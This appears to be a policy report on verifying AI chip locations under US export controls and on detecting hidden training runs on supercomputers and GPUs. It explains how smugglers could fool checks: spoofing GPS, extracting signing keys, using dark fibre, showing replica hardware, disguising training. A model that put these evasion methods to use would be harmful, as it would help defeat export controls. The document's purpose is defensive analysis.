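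The Act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026. Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow.

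### Timing a signal

The remote method with the most support measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an early study of the idea by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls it delay-based verification. Others call it ping-based, after the short test messages that computers send each other. It works like this:

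1. The verifier sets up servers at places it knows and controls.
2. Each chip holds a secret key, a number that it never reveals. The verifier has a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
3. A server sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
4. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
5. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that the right chip replied.
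6. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The operator cannot prepare the reply in advance because the number is random. Placing a decoy computer near the server to forward the challenge to a chip in another country does not help either, because the signal still has to reach the real chip and return, which takes longer.

If the round trip takes t seconds and the signal travels at speed v, the chip's distance d from the server cannot exceed half the distance travelled:

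d ≤ v × t / 2

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the verifier has a server in Singapore. Hainan, an island in the far south of China, is almost 2,000 km away. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. A reply after 25 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 2,500 km, so the chip could be in Johor with a slow connection or in southern China with a fast one.

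A careful verifier would allow for the possibility that the signal travels by radio, which moves through air at nearly 300,000 km per second. A round-trip time of 10 milliseconds would then put the chip within 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan. However, the longest round-trip time that rules out Hainan falls from about 20 milliseconds to about 13.

The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the calculated distance at fibre speed. It is safer to put servers closer to the data centres than to subtract the usual signing time, because a smuggler could make the chip sign faster than usual. If the verifier subtracts 5 milliseconds and the chip signs in 1, a chip 400 km too far away will pass.

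### Ruling places out

A reply can take longer than the distance requires for many innocent reasons, such as a busy network, an indirect cable route or a slow computer, but it can never take less time. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is not far away, but a slow one is very weak evidence of where it is. Repeating the test helps because the verifier needs only one fast reply and can ignore the slow ones.

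With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each and conclude that the chip is somewhere in the overlap. An operator who delays the replies only makes the circles bigger, so the chip's true location stays inside them. The operator can't use delays to make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it must be in Malaysia. But the overlap may cover several countries. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, compared with 3 to 100 metres for GPS.

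The verifier could get a smaller area by estimating the likely distance from typical internet speeds, but the chip would no longer be guaranteed to be inside it. Suppose ordinary traffic covers distance at half the speed of light in fibre. The verifier would then estimate that a 20-millisecond reply came from about 1,000 km away, when a smuggler with a direct private line could have sent it from almost 2,000 km away. IAPS warns of this trick with dark fibre, spare cable that a company can rent for its own use to avoid congestion and detours.

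Even the cautious version is hard to use near a border. If a data centre in northern Vietnam is 100 km from China, a server next to it must get a reply from the chip in under a millisecond to rule out China, and the chip could take that long just to sign the reply. The check is much easier in Johor, Malaysia, which is far from China.

Country-level information would still be useful to an export agency that checks so few of the chips it controls. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the Bureau could at least separate the chips that were very likely not smuggled from the rest. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips have been smuggled into China. An inspector choosing chips at random would need to look for about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If fast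 replies clear 95,000 chips and none of the smuggled ones can fake a reply, the 1,000 are among the remaining 5,000, and 14 random checks give the same chance.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location does not show who is using it. That is why the remote-access rule requires data centres to provide information about their customers. The objection matters less for smuggling, where the violation is the chip's presence in China.

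### Comparing pings with inspections

The most thorough comparison of methods for locating chips so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in October 2026. In his interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said it reviews five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which comes in three forms.

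| Method | How it works | How an operator might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the data centre | Prepare for the visit or show replicas |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends a chip the verifier has chosen | Bring the chip back from China before the deadline |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Stage the scene |
| Inventory management tool | Software lists the chips in a data centre | Falsify the list, since the owner runs the software |
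| GPS | The chip works out its position from satellites | Broadcast false satellite signals |
| Network topology | The chip reports which networks or transmitters it can reach | Falsify the report or imitate the network |
| Pings | Servers time the chip's replies | Extract the chip's secret key |

According to IAPS, equipment that can fool GPS costs about $200. That is a trivial expense for someone hiding even one $30,000 chip. GPS also works poorly inside buildings.

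Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. The researchers recommend that the Bureau initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria, which in practice means inspections or pings.

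Avellar and Grunewald reached a slightly different answer earlier in 2026, when they also rated surprise requests to mail back a chip as highly effective. How well these requests work depends largely on the deadline. A smuggler can fly one chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in a day, but would struggle to return 200 chips overnight from racks in several cities.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than server-based checks in any scenario. The direction of this result is plausible, because a server can test another thousand chips for almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software system of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is less than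 $10 per chip if it covers 100,000 chips.

Still, the simulation compares the two methods by cost-effectiveness. A cheap method can be the more cost-effective one and still leave many diverted chips undetected, particularly if the largest smugglers can defeat it. Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations and that inspections should supplement them, especially to follow up on leads. He also says that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost of evasion would deter. CSET's *export controls* page summarises the cost paper's conclusion as a ping system with a small number of physical inspections.

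### When someone steals the key

The timing test locates whatever device holds the secret key. If a smuggler copies the key out of a chip, a cheap computer in Johor can sign the challenges while the chip works in China. The replies will be fast and the signatures valid, so the verifier will wrongly record that the chip is in Johor, where it should be.

Chip designers try to make keys hard to extract, but the smuggler has the chip and can take as long as necessary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software and firmware methods are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, and that such hardware would probably need a lot more research. It argues that pings would still deter large projects, because the operator would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That holds if each key takes separate work to extract.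 But if one firmware flaw exposes the keys of a whole product line, faking the location of thousands of chips takes little more work than faking the location of one.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by its physical characteristics. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and a hardware fingerprint is a set of measurements that captures the differences. A smuggler can copy a key into another device, but would find it much harder to give that device the same physical characteristics. In small-scale tests, the method recognised previously measured chips with up to 100% accuracy.

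This is a promising proof of concept, but it is far from a system that could cover the whole export trade. A method can get a perfect score in a small test and still have a fairly high error rate. One that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 100 identifications right in a row, and would make about 3,000 mistakes among 100,000 exported chips. A fingerprint would also have to survive software updates and years of heat and wear. And the verifier would need to tie the fingerprint to the timed reply. Otherwise the operator could measure it in China and forward it to Johor, which would defeat the check just as a stolen key would.

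### Chips that are in transit, switched off or cut off

A chip cannot respond to a timing challenge while it is packed in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timing methods therefore provide little information during shipping and warehousing, when smugglers often redirect shipments. Chipmakers used to have employees accompany chips from the factory and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, but this was expensive and open to abuse.

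Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities hid location trackers in selected AI chip shipments they thought likely to go to China. This suits an investigation of a known suspect, but a tracker in the packaging shows only where the packaging is, and a smuggler who expects one can repack the servers.

Pings can track chips after delivery if the buyer has to connect each one within a fixed time. A chip that misses the deadline might be waiting for a building to get its power supply, or it might have been smuggled to China. Chips that connect but later stop responding are also ambiguous, because large data centres always have some machines under repair. An operator can therefore sell a few hundred chips and report them as broken. The verifier could ask to see the broken chips, or have the owner send back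 a sample.

Some data centres, such as those at military and other sensitive sites, are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. For these, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, points to the periodic on-site audits that the Act allows. An exporter should confirm before the sale that a site needs to be offline. Otherwise a smuggler could claim that a site is air-gapped to avoid the pings and hope that no inspector comes.

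Rehman's main criticism of the Act concerns the word "periodic" in its audit requirement, which permits surprise visits but doesn't require them. An operator that knows the date can prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. If chips have been smuggled out, the operator has to fill the empty racks, and short notice would leave less time for this. The replicas in the Super Micro case show that people will do it. An inspector could also pick machines at random and have each one sign a challenge on the spot, which a replica with a copied serial number cannot do.

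### Whether the industry can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, recalled the reaction of NVIDIA's own staff in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

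In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It told Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. By 30 November 2026, NVIDIA had said it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the tool against smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

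The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses telemetry and communication delays to assess whether they are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA also plans to keep visiting customers after delivery, as 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"*.

The largest chip designer already times chips' replies on this scale, so it is hard to argue that the method is infeasible. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also describes a demonstration on H100 chips, and AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that a firmware update could add the feature to existing chips. The Association's other two adjectives are easier to defend. Nobody has published a test of a large system against a well-funded team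 trying to fool it, and such a test would be more useful than another cost estimate.

Fleet Intelligence also gives the seller control of the evidence, because NVIDIA decides which customers must use the tool and sees the results first. Huang told the Senate that the company was committed to sharing information with the government but did not say whether that included the tool's results. To rely on those results, the Bureau would need direct access to them and a list of every chip sold.

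### The dispute over backdoors

China has treated location tracking as a threat to its security. In late July 2025, Beijing summoned NVIDIA's representatives over US tracking efforts and other alleged risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Beijing feared a backdoor, a hidden way into a system that bypasses its security. NVIDIA publicly answered, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

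CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the Act, quotes a clause stating that nothing in it may be construed as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch, which would disable the chip remotely, or geofencing, which would disable it outside a permitted area. The clause keeps the government from using the Act to demand a kill switch but does not stop a company from building one, so the group overstates the clause when it says the Act forbids such features.

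The timing test needs very little information. The server only identifies the chip and measures how long it takes to reply, so the customer's data and model can stay in the data centre. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about where their chips are. But the same IAPS study suggests that regulators might one day disable or slow down chips whose location they cannot confirm. This gives foreign buyers some reason to wonder what a later update might do, whatever the present bill requires.

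Any software that answers messages from outside also creates an ordinary security risk, because attackers can probe it for flaws, and a flaw would affect every data centre that runs it. An independent review of the code could reduce this risk, and Chinese or Malaysian engineers could take part, but they would still have to trust each later update.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether built-in controls would make foreign customers trust American technology less and perhaps turn to other suppliers. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026) reports on a June letter in which firms backing the bill rejected the claim that it would hurt sales abroad. Supporters expect it to increase sales in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, since the US might approve sales more readily if it could tell that the chips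 had stayed there. Neither side has sales figures yet. NVIDIA's requirement for foreign cloud companies could soon provide some, because those customers must now accept location checks or look for another supplier.

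## Universities and public supercomputing centres

A research supercomputer stays in one building for years, so its location is rarely in doubt, but it is much less certain what its hundreds of users run on it. Research centres hold more evidence about what users run than most operators do, because they have to ration scarce machine time.

### Applications, allocations and reports

Researchers who want time on a large public machine have to say what they will use it for. Many of Europe's largest machines come from the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers. Applicants fill in an online form and reviewers judge the project. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the review takes about a month for scientific AI projects and six months for extremely large ones, and successful projects get a 12-month allocation.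 The time is free, but EuroHPC JU requires users of its AI centres to acknowledge the machine in their publications and submit a report at the end.

Applicants in the United States also list the programs they expect to run, and user agreements legally limit what they may do, as Copos and Peisert (2020) explain in *Catch Me If You Can*. A verifier can use the application as a declaration. Unlike a cloud customer's order form, it has already been read by experts in the field.

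The centre then gives the project an account with a share of the machine. Users submit each piece of work as a job to the scheduler, a program that keeps the queue and assigns jobs to free chips. The scheduler also records every job. Centres add up these records to see how much time each project has used and to report to their funders.

### What one job record shows

CC-IN2P3, a French national computing centre for particle physics and astrophysics, has published its job log for 2024. It covers 44.7 million jobs from 945 users, and Cochard and Simon (2026) describe each field in *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset*. The record below is invented, but a scheduler would log fields like these for an AI job:

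| Field | Entry | What an auditor can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and account | u0412, protein-structures | Whose login it was and which project's allocation it used | Who was using the login |
| Job name | run7 | Very little, since the user chose the name | The program, model and data |
| Start and end | 4 March 02:00 to 6 March 02:00 | The job held its chips for 48 hours | How much of that time they were working |
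| Chips | 64 H100s on 16 machines | 3,072 chip-hours | The number of operations performed |
| Data written | 900 GB | The job saved large files | What was in them and where they went next |
| Final state | Completed | The script ended without reporting an error | Whether the job did what the project promised |

The auditor can calculate an upper limit on the job's compute. Even at the H100's 8-bit peak speed, 3,072 chip-hours amount to 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.2% of the EU threshold. One such job doesn't interest a regulator, but several hundred might, so the auditor has to add up all the jobs in a project. The auditor should also total jobs by user, because some users belong to more than one project.

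As with cloud accounts, a random sample of jobs would probably miss the ones that matter, because only 0.1% of CC-IN2P3's jobs went to its main group of GPU machines. The auditor should start with the projects that used the most GPU-hours.

The most useful missing item is the job script, the list of commands that the user submitted. It usually includes the name of the program and often those of the data files. SchedMD's *sacct*, a manual page for the widely used Slurm scheduler, says that Slurm can store the script only if the centre has turned on script storage. A regulator that wants scripts would have to ask the centre to store them before the jobs run.

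Centres keep these logs to manage a queue, so errors that do not disrupt the queue can last a long time. After a software upgrade at CC-IN2P3, the memory readings for 14.6 million jobs became unreliable. The system also collected figures for the amount of data written, but nobody monitored them at the time.

Some work never reaches the scheduler. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, studied Harvard's main research cluster for almost four weeks in July 2026. They found computations that the scheduler had not recorded, running directly on the login machines, which are meant for editing files and submitting jobs. However, login machines are too small for a big training run, and an auditor can compare the logged GPU-hours with the capacity of the cluster's other machines. Harvard's logged jobs used 724,120 GPU-hours, about 60% of what its 2,000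 GPUs could have supplied in that time. In an audit, the centre would have to show that GPUs were idle or under repair for the other 40%.

### Attempts to identify the program

According to *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025), operators of research machines generally know only the names of jobs and programs. Users can change both. Most AI work is written in the Python language, and the program name for a Python job is just the name of the software that runs Python. Several groups have therefore tried to recognise programs by other means.

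Copos and Peisert did their experiments between 2015 and 2017 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. They put one sensor on the power supply of a rack of 36 machines and ran twelve scientific test programs 50 times each. Two programs finished too quickly to use. They then trained a classifier, software that learns to sort examples into categories, to recognise the other ten from their power use.

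When only one program ran at a time, the classifier identified three of the ten programs perfectly and another three well. It did badly on some of the others, finding only 3% of one program's samples and being right only 17% of the time when it named another. Accuracy fell when Copos and Peisert combined the power readings of several programs to imitate a busy rack, although programs that drew a lot of power remained fairly easy to recognise. None of the programs was an AI model, and the classifier could recognise only programs it had been trained on.

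*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,430 AI training jobs that researchers ran on an MIT cluster and labelled with one of 26 types of neural network. The classifiers received one minute of readings from a GPU, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. The best one identified the right network 93% of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job. For the first minute, the best score was 83%, perhaps because many jobs begin the same way, by loading data.

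The classifier's 93% accuracy across 26 types is high, but every job in the set was AI training. The test therefore did not measure whether it could distinguish training from other work, such as a climate simulation, as an auditor of a shared machine would need to do. The networks were also small by today's standards. Many jobs used several GPUs, which would give similar readings, so the score would be too high if some of a job's GPUs were in the training data and others in the test data.

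In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) analysed 75,703 jobs that real users ran in March 2025 on Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer with about 7,000 GPUs. They used telemetry recorded every ten seconds to sort the jobs by the parts of the chip they used. They did not try to identify the software, so the study has no accuracy figure for doing so.

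Its results can still help narrow a search. In 44% of the jobs, the only arithmetic units with significant activity were those for double precision, a number format that simulations often need and AI training rarely does. An auditor could set these jobs aside and look first at those that used the chip's tensor units, which do the matrix multiplications central to AI. Some simulations also use tensor units, so the auditor would still need to ask what those jobs were for. The study also shows why chip-hours can overstate compute. In 12% of the four-GPU jobs, three of the GPUs were idle, because Perlmutter assigns users four even if they ask for one.

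Jakobsche and colleagues checked more directly, by examining the program files. They used fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when files are similar and so can link two versions of a program. An ordinary hash changes completely if a file changes at all. In a trial on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, they matched a program with an uninformative name to a known climate model. Their tool can also list the packages that a Python job loads, which would reveal common AI software. But it could not inspect the contents of containers, which are sealed bundles of software that many AI users rely on. Only 12 volunteers took part in the trial.

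All four studies assumed that users were not hiding anything. Copos and Peisert explicitly excluded evasion, and the MIT researchers ran the jobs themselves. The four studies' results are a reasonable guide to honest users who describe their work badly, but they are of little use for judging users who disguise a training run. Later researchers have tested such disguises by measuring the chips.

### The intrusions of May 2020

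In May 2020, attackers broke into supercomputing centres across Europe. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reported nearly a dozen victims in Switzerland, Germany and the UK. According to the notice, the attackers used stolen login details and mined the cryptocurrency Monero, earning coins by running calculations on the centres' machines.

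Sources still disagree about whether the attackers' purpose was to mine cryptocurrency. The security team of EGI, a federation of research data centres, said a group was targeting academic centres for mining. But SecurityWeek reported that the team had described two incidents that might not be connected. EGI (2020) later said mining software had affected only some of the sites. The University of Edinburgh, which took the UK's national supercomputer offline, called reports of mining there incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).

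A centre might know little about an attack on its own machine. Davenport (2026) describes leading the University of Bath's response to one in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*. Bath's machine had been under attack since about 3 May, but its staff learned of it from other centres' emails on 11 and 12 May. On the evening of 12 May the system administrator saw no sign that the intruders had taken full control. By the next afternoon he thought that they had, and the team shut the machine down for nine days. A week after the first warning, the team could not say whether anything had been taken. Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage, and says that the wider research community still does not know how the attack worked.

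This was a harder test than most audits would be, because outsiders who seize control of a machine can bypass the scheduler and alter its logs. But it shows that a verifier should want copies of the logs stored where the machine's administrators cannot change them.

Authorised users have misused research machines too. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of computer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The universities discovered this misuse, but the number of undetected cases is unknown.

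### Who is behind an account

Laboratories often buy their own machines. A professor with a grant can put a few GPU servers in a department's basement, and the university's central computing staff may have no access to them or not know they exist. The central scheduler will have no record of jobs run on them. Purchase records are the best way to find these machines. C4ADS used such records to trace restricted chips to Chinese universities.

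Shared logins make it hard to tell who did what, and they are a problem wherever colleagues find it quicker to lend a password than to apply for an account. AI agents, programs that write and run code on a user's behalf, now make this even harder. At Harvard, agents work through their users' accounts, so Zheng and colleagues had to infer which actions the agents had taken. Users who ran agents were 19.5% of those observed but submitted 55.8% of the jobs and used 42.7% of the GPU-hours. The account holder can still be held responsible, but may not know what a particular job was for.

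Students and visitors come and go, and half of the 400 users of Bath's machine were students. Davenport notes that heavy users get accounts on as many machines as they can, so one project's compute may be spread over several logs. A centre usually relies on the host professor and the home university to confirm a foreign visitor's identity. It seldom has staff who could trace a foreign institute's links to a military or a blacklisted company.

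Small centres have few staff, and the people who handle security incidents would also have to handle compliance. When the attack reached Bath, the manager of the supercomputer was on paternity leave. A software engineer, a system administrator and the university's security manager handled the attack with Davenport, a professor whose role in running the machine did not appear on any organisation chart. They had no incident plan for the supercomputer.

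Researchers want to publish, and a paper on a new model normally describes the model's size, training data and hardware, which an auditor can compare with the job log. But a paper may appear a year after the work, and failed or abandoned projects may never produce one. Researchers also have good reason to resist officials who ask what they are studying, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and several national constitutions protect academic freedom. Asking only for compute totals would reduce this conflict, as it would for cloud customers.

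### Which laws exempt research

Legislators have used several kinds of exemption:

- **EU AI Act:** The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This depends on the purpose, so a company's laboratory can qualify and a university can lose the exemption by releasing a model for general use. The Act covers free models only if the developer supplies them in the course of a commercial activity, and lawyers could argue about whether a public university does.
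- **New York's RAISE Act:** The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 left out accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. A commercial project at the same university would not have qualified.
- **California's SB 53:** The law has no specific exemption for academic research. A large private university can easily pass the law's revenue test, so in practice the compute threshold is what keeps it out.
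- **The revoked US executive order of 2023:** Its duty to report large clusters applied to organisations of any kind, but a cluster needed roughly 100,000 H100s to reach the limit at 16-bit speed.
- **US export controls:** The results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish are exempt. This covers information and software, so a university still needs a licence to send a restricted chip abroad.

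### Exemption or light reporting

The main argument for exempting universities is that most of them have too little compute to break the rules. If all of Harvard's GPU-hours in the four-week study had come from H100s at 40% utilisation, the total would have been about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and more than a thousand users shared those hours. Checking each of their projects would be expensive and find almost no violations.

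The argument is much weaker for the largest public machines. JUPITER, a EuroHPC supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips and could reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days at the same utilisation. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) invites scientists to use its machines for large language models. The EU's planned AI gigafactories would each have more than 100,000 advanced chips.

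Academic developers are already close to the threshold. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, almost twice as much as DeepSeek's V3. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* lists industry among the systems' users, so a blanket exemption for public centres would also cover companies' work.

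Exempting projects by size would make more sense. A regulator could ignore every project below 10^24 FLOP, or about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. That is nearly as much as everyone at Harvard together used in the study, so a typical university would have nothing to report. A national centre could find the few larger projects by searching its job log, then send the regulator each project's chip-hours and the purpose stated in its application, both of which it already has.

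Clusters owned by individual laboratories would need a separate rule, because about 80 H100s running all year could reach 10^24 FLOP. Universities could keep a register of every cluster above that size. A laboratory might not register its cluster, but it would need about 800 H100s to reach the EU threshold within a year. These would cost $24 million at $30,000 each and draw about a megawatt before cooling, so the university's finance office should notice the purchase, and the power use should be visible in the electricity bill.

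## Telling training from other work by measuring the chips

A job log shows how long a program held its chips, but not what it did. A verifier can learn more by measuring the chips while they run, because training uses electricity in a different pattern from inference. The readings can come from sensors inside the chip, a probe on its power cable or a meter on the building's supply. The studies of university machines assumed that users were not hiding anything. In 2026 researchers tested each kind of reading against operators who try to disguise training, although they simulated the building rather than measuring a real one.

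### Why training leaves a trace

Training repeats one cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In each iteration, the chips make a forward and a backward pass on a batch of examples, then exchange their results and update the parameters. The passes are mostly arithmetic and draw a lot of power. Power draw falls during the exchange and update, which mostly involve moving data.

In training, all the chips must finish one batch before the next can begin, so thousands of them raise and lower their power together. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this as a cycle that repeats about once a second, in which calculation fills 55% to 80% of the time and power drops by about 30% while the chips communicate. The real drop can be much larger. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a study of equipment for smoothing these swings, a large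 cluster's power may fall by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second. An inference service handles requests that start and finish at different times, so its power usually varies without a steady rhythm.

Training also takes about three times as many operations as inference on the same text, because inference skips the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that no disguise can remove this extra work without also stopping the model from learning. That is true of the total, but a verifier who sees a busy chip does not know how much text it is processing, and training on one page can use about as much energy as reading three. In 101 of the 286 non-training set-ups Rahman and Tajdari examined, the ratio of arithmetic to data movement was also within the range typical of training. Detectors therefore look at how the readings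 change over time.

### Readings from inside the chip

NVIDIA's chips already report telemetry to the software that manages them. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the traffic between the chip and the rest of the computer. Collecting these readings does not slow the chip or reveal the customer's code or data. Other researchers used a more detailed profiling tool, which made programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

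The data came from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip, in machines with up to eight chips. Of these runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, to 30-second stretches of readings.

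The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the half-minute stretches of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. At that rate, a chip doing permitted work all day would be wrongly flagged about 88 times, so a monitor would have to combine many readings before raising an alarm.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on chips it had not been fitted to. When they fitted it to eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate. When they fitted it to a single consumer chip, its accuracy was often below 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware but would not need to start again with every new chip.

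The researchers tested disguises in five rounds, each time inventing new ones and then refitting the classifier to catch them. They also left out one family of disguises at a time and tested the classifier on that family, to imitate an operator who invents a new disguise. On average, the classifier detected 92.2% of the disguised training. The two hardest families came from the last round, in which the evader had studied the previous version of the classifier. It detected 87% of one and 43% of the other. Before refitting, the best of these attacks had escaped detection 94% of the time, and after refitting none did. A regulator should therefore keep its classifier secret and update it often, though the first operator to use a new disguise may still escape detection for a while.

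Disguised training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, because the chips have to exchange data. This is encouraging because the runs that regulators care about are large. Reaching the EU threshold in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilisation. But the experiment tested only NVIDIA chips, at most eight in one machine, and larger clusters use different connections between machines.

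On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. The readings agreed well during ordinary work. Several disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, and the plug recorded the extra power use while the chip's sensors missed it. An outside meter can therefore expose some disguises that telemetry alone would miss. It also helps with the more basic problem that an operator with full control of a machine can falsify its telemetry.

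### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured one H200 chip from outside by clamping a current probe around its power cables. The probe senses the magnetic field that the current produces. An auditor can own such a probe, and the operator's software cannot change what it records. The probe took about 10 million readings a second, compared with one a second for the telemetry, but measured only current.

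The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. These covered 25 non-AI tasks and 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

The parameter update was the clearest sign of training. The chip's memory limits how fast it can do the update, so the current dips briefly and changes more slowly. Almost all the useful information was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles per second. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only to 95%. Slower equipment is likely to be cheaper and may also reveal less about the operator's model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered a model's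 design and weights from chips' physical emissions, so an operator has good reason to object to faster recording than the check needs.

They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises and tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% under the other. An extra rule that looked for the dip during the update raised this to at least 98%. They set the rule to avoid any false alarms on ordinary recordings, but it raised some on recordings they had not used to set it. In the examples they published, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

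The test was easier than real monitoring in several ways. It used one chip, and each recording contained one job running continuously. Every training recording included at least one complete update, whereas an update of a larger model might take longer than five seconds. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, but a commercial service also generates answers, which loads the chip differently.

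### Checking that the work matches its declaration

Both of these classifiers learn what training looks like from examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested recording what the operator is allowed to do and flagging everything else. The operator declares its work, the verifier records that work running on the operator's own chip, and a monitor compares later readings with these recordings. The verifier does not have to anticipate how an operator might disguise training. To avoid being flagged, an operator would have to make training look like its declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

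Kimpson put a current probe on a single H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared activities were generating answers, processing prompts and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted monitoring software only to recordings of these activities, then used it to score how unusual each five-second window was. It raised an alarm when three of five successive windows scored above a threshold.

The software flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows under each of five kinds of disguise. Kimpson then ran the monitor on a full day of recordings that contained 188 usable episodes of hidden training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. It detected all 188, though in 47 of them an alarm was already on when the episode began. In the others, the median delay before an alarm was 3 seconds.

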